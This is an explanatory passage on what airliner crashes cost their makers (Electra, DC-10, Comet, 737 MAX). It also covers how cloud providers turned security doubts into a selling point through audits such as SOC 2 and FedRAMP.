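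Airlines also wanted the Electra once Lockheed had repaired it. By late 1961 they reported high passenger loads again. In 1963 and 1964 buyers offered close to the original price of $2.5 million for used Electras. They would probably not have offered that much if they had thought the aircraft was dangerous or that passengers would refuse to board it.

Lockheed still paid heavily for the fault. It lost an estimated $57 million on the Electra, plus an estimated $55 million in lawsuits. If the $57 million includes the repairs, Lockheed would have lost about $32 million even without them.

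### The DC-10

The DC-10, a three-engine wide-body jet, entered service in August 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outward, and a handler could close it without fully locking it. In June 1972 this door blew off an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots landed safely. The FAA let McDonnell Douglas fix the door voluntarily instead of ordering it to. On March 3, 1974, the door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the changes. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed the cabin floor and damaged the control cables beneath it. All 346 people on board died when the aircraft crashed near Paris.

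The FAA then required changes to the door, but it grounded the DC-10 only after the 1979 Chicago crash, which began when an engine fell off. Mechanics had cracked the structure that held the engine by using a forklift to remove the two as one unit. The FAA banned that shortcut, required new inspections and later ordered improvements to the stall warnings.

The DC-10's closest competitor, the Lockheed L-1011, also had three engines and carried about as many passengers, so comparing their sales helps separate the effect of the crashes from that of the market. The table excludes the tankers that McDonnell Douglas built for the US Air Force.

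| Years | DC-10s delivered | L-1011s delivered | DC-10's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–73 | 122 | about 56 | 69% |
| 1974–79 | 176 | about 115 | 60% |
| 1980–89 | 88 | about 78 | 53% |

The jump in oil prices and the recession of the mid-1970s hurt both the DC-10 and the L-1011. DC-10 deliveries fell from 57 in 1973 to 14 in 1977, and L-1011 deliveries fell from about 40 in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978. The drop in DC-10 deliveries is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to the Paris crash.

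The DC-10's share declined, and the crashes may have contributed. If it had kept its 60% share after 1979, McDonnell Douglas would have delivered about 12 more aircraft. The loss could be larger, because airlines had placed the orders for many of the 1980 and 1981 deliveries before the Chicago crash. It could also be zero, because the L-1011 had started late after its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in 1971, and Lockheed had no long-range version to match the DC-10's until 1979. Both would have made the DC-10's share fall over time even if nobody had been afraid of it.

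The L-1011 sold poorly, though many airlines should have turned to it if they had been avoiding the DC-10 out of fear. Lockheed needed to sell about 500 to break even but sold half that number, and in 1981 it announced that it would stop building the plane. The two makers had split a market too small for both, and airlines were turning to wide-bodies with two engines, which burned less fuel. McDonnell Douglas had designed a two-engine DC-10, but its board turned the project down in July 1973, before the Paris crash, because no American airline had ordered it. That left the market for two-engine wide-bodies to the Airbus A300 and later the Boeing 767.

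Some customers kept buying DC-10s after the Chicago crash. The Air Force bought 60 tankers, most of them ordered after the crash, and Federal Express bought new freighters. Neither had to persuade nervous passengers to board, so their orders show that expert buyers trusted the aircraft, but not that passenger airlines could ignore the crash. However, most passengers who avoided the DC-10 after its 1989 crash at Sioux City were flying on it again within two months, so their avoidance gave an airline little reason to reject an aircraft it would fly for 20 years.

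McDonnell Douglas launched an updated version of the DC-10, the MD-11, in 1986. McDonnell Douglas and later Boeing built 200 of them. The new name may have helped, though McDonnell Douglas had already renamed its smaller airliners in the same way.

### What the Comet lost

The Comet is the best evidence that crashes can do a maker lasting commercial harm. Lockheed had a repair for the Electra within months, and the DC-10 was flying again after 37 days. De Havilland needed more than four years to return the Comet to airline service, long enough for Boeing and Douglas to develop larger jets and sell them to airlines that had been waiting for Comets.

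The delay seems to have hurt de Havilland more than lasting distrust did. Passengers filled the first Comet to fly after the Elba crash, and airlines outside Britain, including Aerolíneas Argentinas and Mexicana, bought the Comet 4. But even an airline that fully trusted the redesigned aircraft had good reason to prefer the 707. Switching costs could not protect de Havilland either, because few airlines had Comets in service and those that did could no longer fly them.

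De Havilland could have found the fault with a short test. When investigators put a Comet that had already made about 1,230 flights into a water tank, its cabin burst after about 1,830 more simulated flights. Even at six minutes each, those would take about eight days of continuous pumping. Until 1956, British rules did not require such a test on a cabin that engineers had not already strained.

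## The 737 MAX: what two crashes cost Boeing

Boeing, like de Havilland, could have found the fault before anyone died. In 2015 one of its engineers questioned whether new flight-control software on the 737 MAX should depend on a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and 346 people died in two crashes. The crashes directly cost Boeing about $20 billion, mostly because regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Much less of the cost came from airlines or passengers avoiding the plane.

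### The software and the race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Six weeks later Boeing announced the MAX, a version of the 737, first certified in 1967, with larger engines. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) cites a Boeing executive's estimate that putting new engines on the 737 would cost 10% to 15% as much as developing a new aircraft, or roughly $1 billion to $1.8 billion.

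The new engines sat higher and farther forward, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had also misfired on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

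Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had concealed it from them. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, but one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten.

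Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per MAX if simulator training proved necessary, or $150 million in total for the airline's first order of 150. Cheap training was a selling point, but the airlines that valued it could not see the risk that came with it.

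### The grounding

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, so the next four months give some idea of how airlines react when regulators don't ground a plane. Lion Air threatened to cancel its remaining orders, but most customers kept accepting new aircraft.

After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on March 13, 2019. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

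Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery (Corry, *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*, 2026), so the grounding cut off most of Boeing's income from the MAX. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and, according to AirInsight, ended up with about 450 finished but undelivered.

### What Boeing paid, and to whom

By January 2020, before the criminal case, Boeing expected the grounding to cost $18.6 billion, the sum of the first three rows below. Fortune (2020) reported the last additions to that total, including $2.6 billion more for airlines.

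| Cost | Amount | Who received it, or what caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions to airlines | $8.3 billion | Airlines with grounded or late aircraft |
| Higher cost of building 737s | $6.3 billion | Slower production |
| Restarting production and deliveries | $4 billion (forecast) | The production halt |
| Criminal settlement, 2021 | $744 million | $244 million to the government, $500 million to victims' families |
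| Agreement to end the criminal case, 2025 | About $1.1 billion | The government, families, and safety work at Boeing |

Many reports put the 2021 settlement at $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that is for airlines and overlaps with the concessions in the first row. The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020* puts the new charge at $744 million.

Prosecutors had accused Boeing of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the settlement let it avoid a conviction if it improved its compliance. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for the payments in the last row, and the judge dismissed the case in November.

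Fines were only about $490 million of the roughly $20 billion the crashes cost Boeing. Boeing paid airlines far more in compensation, but this is poor evidence that they had lost faith in the MAX, because an airline that badly wanted its aircraft would have had at least as large a claim for the delay as one that no longer wanted them.

Boeing's bill was also unusually large relative to the harm. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the 346 deaths amount to a loss of $4.9 billion, and Boeing paid about four times that. After ordinary crashes, an airline's shareholders lost only about 2% of the value of the lives lost. The two measures differ, since Boeing's figure is before tax, but that can't explain a gap this wide, and the grounding explains more of it. Boeing's direct costs were also well above the $10 billion to $12 billion it would have cost to develop a completely new aircraft.

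### Separating the pandemic from the grounding

Boeing lost a record $11.9 billion in 2020, but the MAX was only one cause. Boeing (2021) also blamed the pandemic and reported a $6.5 billion charge on the 777X, a delayed long-haul jet.

Revenue shows the grounding's effect more clearly because the grounding began a year before the pandemic. AirInsight reports that Boeing's revenue fell by $42.9 billion between 2018 and 2020, with about $24.5 billion of the drop coming by the end of 2019.

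Airbus's deliveries fell 34% in 2020, which is a rough measure of the pandemic's effect on a manufacturer whose aircraft weren't grounded. If Boeing's deliveries had fallen by the same proportion from their 2018 level of 806, it would have delivered about 530 aircraft, but it delivered only 157. Most of the shortfall of about 370 was due to the grounding, though Boeing also had manufacturing problems with its 787.

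### Canceled orders

Some customers turned away from the MAX because of the crashes. In March 2019 the Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel its orders for 49 of the planes, saying that its passengers had lost confidence. That July the Saudi airline Flyadeal dropped a provisional order for 30 and chose the A320neo.

Most cancellations came in 2020, when customers canceled more than 600 MAX orders, or roughly one in seven. Airbus, which faced the same pandemic, lost 115 orders, fewer than one in 60. Part of the difference comes from the contracts, which generally let buyers cancel without a penalty once an aircraft was a year late. The grounding had made many MAXs that late, and the pandemic then gave airlines a reason to cancel, whatever they thought of the aircraft's safety. An airline with an A320neo on order might have wanted to cancel just as much but would have lost its deposits.

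Divakaruni and Navarro cite a 2020 estimate that Boeing lost up to $60 billion from 1,200 canceled orders, on top of $21 billion in direct costs. The $60 billion is equivalent to $50 million per aircraft, which is close to the selling price, and Boeing would have spent most of that on building the planes. At a 10% profit margin, the loss from the cancellations was nearer $6 billion, and less if Boeing later found other buyers.

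### What US airlines and their passengers paid

Southwest, American and United were the three US airlines flying the MAX when the FAA grounded it. Divakaruni and Navarro compared fares on the routes where these airlines had used it with fares on other routes in 2018 and 2019. They also measured how much of each airline's flying on a route had been on the MAX, since the grounding should affect an airline more if it had used the plane more.

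Average fares on the affected routes rose by $1.85, or just under 1%. Southwest's rose by $4.12, or 1.7%, while American's and United's showed no clear change. Southwest had flown two-thirds of all US MAX flights and could replace the planes only with older 737s, which burn about 30% more fuel per seat. American and United had a wider choice of spare aircraft.

Fuel explains only a small part of Southwest's fare increase. The estimates imply that fares rose by about $41 on a route it had flown entirely with the MAX, while extra fuel cost $8 per seat. Divakaruni and Navarro attribute the rest to a shortage of aircraft, which left Southwest with few spares, pushed its fleet closer to the limit and made each seat more valuable. When they compared airlines on the same route, the estimated increase fell to about $20. Competitors seem to have raised their fares too, which would make this comparison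 understate the effect.

Passengers therefore paid part of the cost of the grounding, and some of Southwest's competitors probably gained from it. The higher fares did not make up for Southwest's losses. The airline estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and Boeing later compensated it for part of this. The study can't show whether passengers would have avoided the MAX, because no MAX planes were carrying passengers during the grounding.

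### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so others could repair nearby rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back.

This failure pointed to careless work in the factory and had nothing to do with MCAS. In some ways that was worse for Boeing, because a software update could not fix careless work. The FAA briefly grounded most MAX 9s and barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation.

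The FAA's cap of 38 planes a month cost Boeing little at first. For most of 2024 Boeing was building fewer than that anyway, because it had slowed the line to correct mistakes and its machinists went on strike for over seven weeks. The cap probably began to matter in mid-2025, when production reached 38 a month. The FAA raised the cap to 42 that October. Boeing (2026) reported 447 deliveries of 737s in 2025, or about 37 a month.

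### Deliveries lost to Airbus

Boeing and Airbus were almost level in 2018. Boeing has delivered fewer aircraft every year since:

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share | What held Boeing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% | |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% | Grounding |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% | Grounding and pandemic |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36% | Pandemic, 787 manufacturing faults |
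| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% | 787 faults, supply shortages |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% | Supply shortages |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% | Door plug and strike |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% | Production cap |
| January–October 2026 | 524 | 621 | 46% | Shortage of 737 wings |

From 2019 to 2025 Airbus delivered about 2,160 more aircraft than Boeing. The crashes can't account for the whole gap, because the 787's faults and the strike also reduced Boeing's deliveries and had other causes. Airbus's total also includes the A220, a smaller jet it took over from the Canadian maker Bombardier in 2018. The A220 made up 93 of Airbus's 793 deliveries in 2025 (Airbus, 2026). Without those, Boeing's share that year would have been 46%.

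The recovery in 2025 was also smaller than the 72% rise in deliveries suggests, because the strike had reduced the 2024 total. Deliveries in 2025 were 14% higher than in 2023.

Boeing is still struggling to build aircraft fast enough. Catchpole (2026), in *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*, reports that Boeing will miss its 2026 target of about 500 737s. The company expects to reach 47 a month in early 2027. Corry estimates that Boeing will deliver about 43 aircraft in November and Airbus 82 to 90, which would bring the year's total to about 567 for Boeing and 703 to 711 for Airbus. Airbus is also struggling, as it would need about 160 deliveries in December to meet its target of 870, and its monthly record is 138.

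### The recovery in orders

Boeing took 1,173 net orders in 2025 and Airbus took 889, giving Boeing its first lead since 2018. Some reports give Boeing's total as 1,075, which is 1,175 new orders less 100 cancellations (AIAA, *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018*, 2026). The higher figure probably includes an accounting adjustment. US rules require Boeing to remove an order from its official count when it doubts that the customer will go through with it, and to restore the order if the doubt passes. Restoring 98 more orders than it removed would account for the difference.

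The lower figure is more comparable with Airbus's, because both are new orders minus cancellations. On that basis, Boeing led by 186 aircraft instead of 284.

Airbus still had the larger backlog at the end of 2025, with 8,754 aircraft. Hürriyet Daily News' *Boeing reclaims top spot in annual orders over Airbus* (2026) gives Boeing's as 6,720, or 6,130 after the accounting adjustment. The adjusted figure is slightly above Boeing's backlog of nearly 5,900 at the end of 2018, so Boeing has replaced the orders it lost, though it can't recover the years of low deliveries.

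In October 2026 Boeing booked 165 orders and had no cancellations, its best October since 1997, but 140 of the orders came from one leasing company, Avolon. Airbus booked 202 that month, according to APA's *Airbus vor hektischem Endspurt* (2026).

### Why airlines kept buying

An airline that refused to buy from Boeing had to turn to Airbus, because China's Comac has a competing jet but builds too few to be a real alternative outside China. Switching would have been especially expensive for Southwest, which flies only 737s. Airlines might have punished Boeing more if as many manufacturers had been competing as in the 1950s.

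Airbus's full order books also helped Boeing, though they can't easily explain Boeing's lead in orders in 2025. At that year's pace, Airbus would need 11 years to deliver its backlog, and Boeing slightly longer to deliver its unadjusted backlog. A new customer could not expect a shorter wait at Boeing unless Boeing raised production faster than Airbus or had an aircraft from a canceled order to sell.

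Trade diplomacy may have decided whether Boeing or Airbus won more orders. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, Qatar Airways ordered 160 long-haul Boeings. Without that order, Boeing's lead would have shrunk from 186 aircraft to 26, and if Airbus had won it, Airbus would have finished 134 ahead. Qatar Airways might have bought Boeings anyway, since it already flew many. None of the 160 was a MAX, so the order doesn't show that airlines had come to trust that aircraft.

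Boeing has also lost orders because of politics. In 2022 Chinese airlines ordered 292 Airbus jets, and Boeing blamed tensions between the United States and China. Poor safety therefore doesn't explain all of the market share Boeing lost after the crashes.

Better quality is the least convincing explanation for the recovery in orders, because orders recovered before quality did. Boeing took 1,314 net orders in 2023, more than in 2025, and the door plug blew out on 5 January 2024. Boeing's orders fell 71% in 2024, but Airbus's also fell 61% after an exceptional 2023, so the door plug could explain at most the difference between the two. Better quality has probably helped deliveries more, since the FAA would not have raised the production cap without it.

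Order counts also don't show what concessions Boeing made to win the orders. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAXs in December 2020, just after the grounding ended, and said it had received a discount. Boeing and Airbus don't publish the prices airlines pay, so some of what the crashes cost Boeing may be hidden in lower prices.

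## How cloud providers turned security from an obstacle into a selling point

A company that distrusted cloud providers in 2008 could keep running its own computers, whereas airlines that had lost faith in Boeing could turn only to Airbus. Many companies did keep their own computers and gave security as the reason. A few years later, the CIA and some large banks were renting computing power from Amazon, and providers were telling customers that their data would be safer in the cloud. Providers largely overcame the security objection, but companies rarely name security in surveys as a main reason for moving to the cloud.

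### What buyers said in 2008 and 2009

In 2008, the market-research firm IDC asked 244 IT executives and business managers to rate nine possible problems with cloud services. IDC's *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008) reports that security ranked first, with about 75% of respondents rating it a serious problem, compared with 63% each for performance and availability. Security ranked first again when IDC surveyed 263 people in 2009. Network Computing's *IDC Survey* (2010) reports 87% for security, 83.5% for availability and 83% for performance.

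Worry about security probably didn't grow by 12 points in a year, because IDC seems to have changed how it counted answers. It used a five-point scale, and its 2008 chart of the cloud's benefits counted only ratings of 4 or 5. The chart of problems seems to have done the same. *Bringing Cloud Into the Enterprise*, a set of IDC slides by Gens, shows that the 2009 percentages also include ratings of 3. Someone who rated security a 3 therefore counted as worried in 2009 but apparently not in 2008.

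IDC sells research to technology suppliers. Its *New IDC IT Cloud Services Survey* (Gens, 2009) advised them to put the chart of worries about cloud services on the wall and work down it from security, the top worry, because the suppliers who dealt with these worries best would gain market share.

Other surveys that year put security first too. In Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption*, about half of the more than 2,200 respondents in five countries gave security and privacy as their top reason for not renting servers. In a survey by Unisys, which sells IT services, 51% of 312 respondents named security and data privacy as their top concern (Burt, 2009, *Security Key Concern in Cloud Computing, Unisys Survey Finds*).

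Some of the gloomier survey results should be given less weight. According to Computerwoche's *Survey casts doubt on cloud adoption*, one analyst wrote that an "overwhelming 85% majority" of companies would stay out of the cloud in 2009 for fear of poor security, but that figure counts the 38% that hadn't decided along with the 47% that weren't considering the cloud. Security Today's *Survey* (2010) reports that nearly half of 1,809 American IT professionals thought the cloud's risks outweighed its benefits. All of them belonged to ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, and whose work therefore involves looking for risks.

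Companies were moving to the cloud despite these fears. In May 2010 Gens reported that they spent 14.4% of their IT budgets on clouds and expected to spend 20.2% by 2013. These figures include private clouds, which a company can run on its own machines, so they overstate how much buyers trusted outside providers.

### Shared machines, lost control and foreign courts

Cloud computing is cheap partly because many customers share the same hardware. Software divides one computer into several virtual ones, and each customer sees only its own. Buyers feared that a flaw in this software would let one customer read another's data. In *Cloud Computing*, a report for the European Union's network security agency, Catteddu and Hogben (2009) listed this among the main risks, though they noted that such attacks were rarer and much harder than attacks on ordinary operating systems. Sharing hardware also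 made data harder to delete, because a provider can't destroy a disk that holds other customers' files.

Sharing a data center also exposed companies to each other's legal troubles. In March 2009 the FBI raided a data center in Dallas while investigating one company that used it. According to *A View of Cloud Computing*, other companies with computers in the building were offline for days, and some went out of business.

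Customers also had to give up control. A provider runs the lowest layer of software and can use it to get around most of the protections a customer adds. *A View of Cloud Computing* expected customers to rely on contracts and courts to deter a dishonest provider, and on encryption to limit the damage from a careless one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services helped pay for that research, so its optimism about security deserves some caution. Catteddu and Hogben warned that contracts might not commit the provider to security work that the customer could no longer do itself.

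Storing data abroad raised legal problems. Some countries required companies to keep certain records within their borders, and European customers worried that American courts could order a provider to hand over their files. Amazon already let customers choose between storage in the United States and in Europe, but storing files in Europe did not remove the worry about American courts, because Amazon was an American company.

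The security case for the cloud rested on economies of scale. Suppose a provider with 10,000 customers spends $100 million a year on security. That is $10,000 per customer, less than one security engineer's salary, but each customer benefits from the full $100 million. Michael Pearl, a partner at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, told Network Computing that security had to be a core skill for providers, while many companies neglected it in their own data centers. But a provider holding 10,000 companies' data is also a much more attractive target for attackers.

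### Dividing the work

Providers answered the complaint about lost control by spelling out which security jobs were theirs. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), does this in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware and the software that separates customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data and the settings that control who can reach it.

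How the provider and customer divide security work depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to install security updates on its operating system and configure its firewall. AWS maintains the operating system for its file storage service, but the customer still decides who may read the files. Customers can make fewer mistakes when the provider takes over more of the work.

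This arrangement made clear to buyers what they still had to do, and it protected the provider. If a customer leaves its files open to the public and a stranger copies them, AWS can truthfully say that its own part of the system worked. Car makers were in a similar position with seat belts, which protected only the people who buckled up.

### What a SOC 2 audit covers

A customer who knows which security tasks belong to the provider still can't see whether the provider does them. Large customers used to ask to do their own inspections, and Catteddu and Hogben described providers as "swamped with requests for audits". In a hypothetical case, 1,000 customers each carrying out a $20,000 inspection would spend $20 million examining the same buildings and procedures, while a single audit costing $500,000 could replace most of that work.

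American accountants had a standard, SAS 70, for examining outside firms whose work affected a client's financial statements. Cloud customers often asked for SAS 70 reports on security, which the standard did not cover. In 2011 the accountants' professional body introduced SOC 2 to cover security. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explains how SOC 2 works.

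The provider hires and pays the accountant. Its managers choose which services the audit covers and which of five subjects it examines: security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. They also write a description of the system and its controls (the procedures meant to keep it secure) and state that the description is fair. In a type 1 audit, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is accurate and whether the controls would work if people followed them. A type 2 audit also tests whether the controls worked over a period the managers choose.

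The customer receives the description, the managers' statement and the accountant's opinion. A type 2 report also lists the tests and their results, so a careful reader can see which controls failed and decide whether the failures matter. The reports are for customers and other named readers who know enough to understand them. To show the public, a provider can buy a shorter and much less detailed report, called SOC 3.

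One control might be a rule that the provider cancels employees' passwords on the day they leave. If 2,000 people left during the year and the provider missed the deadline for 40 of them (2%), an accountant who checked 25 departures at random would have a 60% chance (0.98^25) of finding no problem. The accountant could then honestly report finding none, even though 40 former employees had been able to log in for a while after leaving.

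A clean report also doesn't show that the system would withstand a skilled attacker, since the accountant tests the provider's own controls and the standard doesn't require an attempt to break in. The report doesn't cover services the managers left out, anything that happened after the reporting period, or the security work that falls to the customer. The provider can also hire a different accountant the next year, which gives the current one a reason to be lenient.

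Buyers can compare products more easily with crash-test ratings than with SOC 2 reports. IIHS, which insurers fund, grades every car on the same test and publishes the results, including the bad ones. SOC 2 has no grades, and outsiders can't compare rival providers' reports, so a provider with excellent security and one with barely adequate security can both show a clean opinion. A provider that spends more on security than the audit requires gains no sales from buyers who only check that a report exists.

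ISO 27001, an international standard, has similar limits. A certifier checks whether the company has a systematic way to identify and handle its security risks. The certificate lasts three years, with an inspection each year, and the company can show it to anyone. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2010. Customers could tell from it that AWS managed its risks methodically, but not how large the remaining risks were.

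### FedRAMP and the CIA

US federal agencies duplicated one another's inspections too. In December 2011 the government set up FedRAMP, a program that lets agencies reuse a single security review of a provider. The provider still pays the assessor, but the government writes the list of requirements, which is longer for more sensitive data. Assessors also try to break into the provider's systems, and the provider must keep reporting flaws after approval.

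Cloud providers need FedRAMP approval to sell to federal agencies, because government policy requires agencies to use approved services. Approval was worth more to the providers that got it early, because the process often takes a year or more and they could sell to agencies while their rivals waited. The process can also cost over $1 million, which a small company might never earn back.

In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM protested, and the GAO's ruling put IBM's price at about $94 million and Amazon's at $148 million, so the CIA was willing to pay over 50% more for Amazon's offer. The GAO recommended reopening the bidding, but a federal judge sided with Amazon that October. The CIA had judged Amazon's technology better and IBM's offer riskier in general, so the $54 million difference can't be read as the price of better security.

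The CIA's contract was a remarkable endorsement of an online retailer's computing business, and it made it hard to argue that the cloud was too dangerous for ordinary companies. But it didn't prove that the public cloud was safe for them. Amazon built the CIA a separate cloud on the government's own premises, cut off from the public internet and used only by intelligence agencies. The CIA had to trust Amazon's engineers, but it avoided two things that worried commercial buyers: sharing machines with strangers and sending data off their premises.

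Amazon's advantage with the CIA didn't last either. In 2020 the agency chose five companies for its next cloud contract, including Microsoft, Google and IBM.

### Banks and their regulators

Banks had to satisfy regulators as well as themselves. In 2012 American bank regulators said they regarded cloud computing as another form of outsourcing, with the same basic risks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority went further in 2016, saying it saw no fundamental reason why firms could not use public clouds and still comply with its rules. Firms stayed responsible for their data and had to ensure that their auditors and the regulator could get access to the provider.

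At an Amazon conference in October 2015, the chief information officer of Capital One, a large American bank, said the bank believed it could operate more securely in Amazon's cloud than in its own data centers. A customer was now citing security as a selling point for the cloud, although a 2019 breach of the bank's cloud data made the remark look rash.

Regulators accepted the cloud but still scrutinize its safety. Since January 2025, an EU law has let financial supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. That November, they named 19 companies for this oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They are concerned partly because so many banks depend on the same few providers.

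### When buyers changed their minds

Security remained the most common worry for years after the first audits. *A survey study on major technical barriers affecting the decision to adopt* (2017) reviews industry surveys from 2011 to 2013. In one by NTT, a telecommunications company that sells cloud services, 89% of public-sector respondents named security as a primary concern. In another, by the publisher IDG, 66% of IT leaders had concerns about security. One of the surveys didn't explain its methods clearly, according to the review.

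Confidence in the cloud was growing nonetheless. *Determining Training Needs for Cloud Infrastructure Investigations using I-STRIDE* (2015) cites North Bridge, a venture capital firm that surveyed the cloud market annually, as evidence, and adds that security was sometimes secondary to cutting costs.

A survey that Microsoft commissioned in 2013 may be the earliest in which large numbers of buyers credited the cloud with better security. Among small and medium-sized companies already using the cloud, 94% said they had gained security benefits they didn't have before. But Microsoft was selling cloud services to such companies, and the figure leaves out any that avoided or left the cloud because they thought it was less secure.

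The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Cloud Balancing Act for IT* (January 2016) reported on a survey of more than 200 executives and IT managers. The alliance is an industry group, and Skyhigh Networks, a seller of cloud security software, sponsored the survey. About 65% of IT leaders said the cloud was at least as secure as software on their own premises. Their main obstacle, which 67.8% named, was enforcing their own company's security rules in the cloud. That shifted the problem from the provider's share of security work to the customer's, which Skyhigh's products addressed.

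In the same survey, security was rarely the reason for moving to the cloud. Channel Insider reports that the biggest benefits respondents named were lower costs (71.8%), faster implementation (69.2%) and a better experience for users (49.4%). Speed and cost were also the main attractions in IDC's 2008 and 2009 surveys.

In a paper on Oracle's website, IDC (2016) found that 72% of 245 respondents named security concerns as a challenge in adopting the cloud. This seems to contradict the 65% figure from the other 2016 survey, but they can both be right, because a manager may think the cloud is as safe as the company's own computers and still worry about security in both places. A high percentage of buyers can therefore keep naming security as a challenge long after they have stopped seeing it as a reason to avoid the cloud. A 2021 review of cloud business software, *Prioritising Organisational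 Factors Impacting Cloud ERP Adoption and the Critical Issues*, describes security as both a critical problem and a factor in successful adoption.

Flexera, which sells software for controlling cloud spending, surveys companies every year about their challenges with the cloud. In 2023, 82% of respondents named managing cloud spending as a challenge and 79% named security. It was the first time in more than a decade that spending had ranked above security, and it stayed first in 2024 and 2025. Flexera profits when companies worry about their cloud bills, but that was also true in the years when security ranked first.

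| Year | Survey | Respondents | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | IDC | 244 | Security is a serious problem (probably ratings of 4 or 5) | About 75% |
| 2009 | Gens, for IDC | 263 | Security is a worry (ratings of 3, 4 or 5) | 87% |
| 2009 | Forrester | Over 2,200 | Security and privacy are the top reason for not using the cloud | 49% of large firms, 51% of smaller ones |
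| 2016 | Cloud Security Alliance | Over 200 | The cloud is at least as secure as the company's own software | 65% |
| 2016 | IDC | 245 | Security is a challenge in adopting the cloud | 72% |
| 2023 | Flexera | 750 | Security is a challenge for cloud users | 79% |

The percentages can't be read as a trend, because nearly every row measures something different. The change in the questions is still some evidence. In 2009 Forrester was asking companies why they stayed out of the cloud, but by 2023 Flexera was asking about the difficulties of using it.

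### Are cloud customers breached less often?

Some cloud providers present security as a reason to use the cloud. One provider interviewed for *The Adoption of Cloud Computing in the Field of Genomics Research* said that people lose laptops and memory sticks, which matters less if the data is in the cloud, and called some researchers' doubts "emotional". A review of cloud services in medicine, *Rethinking the Meaning of Cloud Computing for Health Care*, found ten services that aimed to offer better data security. It points out that providers can afford security measures that many hospitals can't. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with a count of breaches.

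Alert Logic, a company that sells security monitoring, analyzed 2.2 billion security events and found fewer incidents at service providers than on customers' own premises, where common configuration errors were also twelve times as likely. *Improved 3-Dimensional Security in Cloud Computing* (2014) repeats these results.

Such comparisons favor the cloud even if moving there makes no difference, because companies moved standard systems such as email first and kept their old, custom-built software in their own data centers. Suppose a modern system has a 1% chance of a breach each year and an old one 4%, wherever they run. If 90% of systems in the cloud are modern, but only 30% of those in companies' own data centers are, the breach rates are 1.3% in the cloud and 3.1% in the data centers. The cloud would look less than half as dangerous, but moving an old system there unchanged would not make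 it safer.

A better study would follow the same companies before and after they moved to the cloud and compare them with similar companies that did not move, much as Rohlfs and colleagues compared cars from just before and after they gained air bags. Independent evidence of that quality is scarce, partly because many companies never disclose their breaches. The claim that cloud customers are safer is probably true for small firms without security staff, but much less certain for a large bank with hundreds of security engineers.

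### Security for an extra fee

Providers also began to charge separately for security. Microsoft said in January 2021 that its security business had brought in more than $10 billion over the previous 12 months. Two years later the figure was more than $20 billion, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

Not all of this is cloud revenue, since Microsoft also sells tools that protect customers' own computers. It sells much of its security software in bundles and decides for itself how much of the price to count as security. In 2022 its E3 package for large companies had a list price of $36 per user per month. The E5 package, which added telephone and data-analysis features as well as more advanced security, cost $57. An employer with 10,000 staff would have paid an extra $2.5 million a year for E5, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of that was for security.

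Revenue is also not the same as profit. In 2021 Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years, an average of $4 billion a year. If it spent that much in 2022, its security sales that year were about five times its spending, although the spending also protected products that Microsoft would have had to secure anyway.

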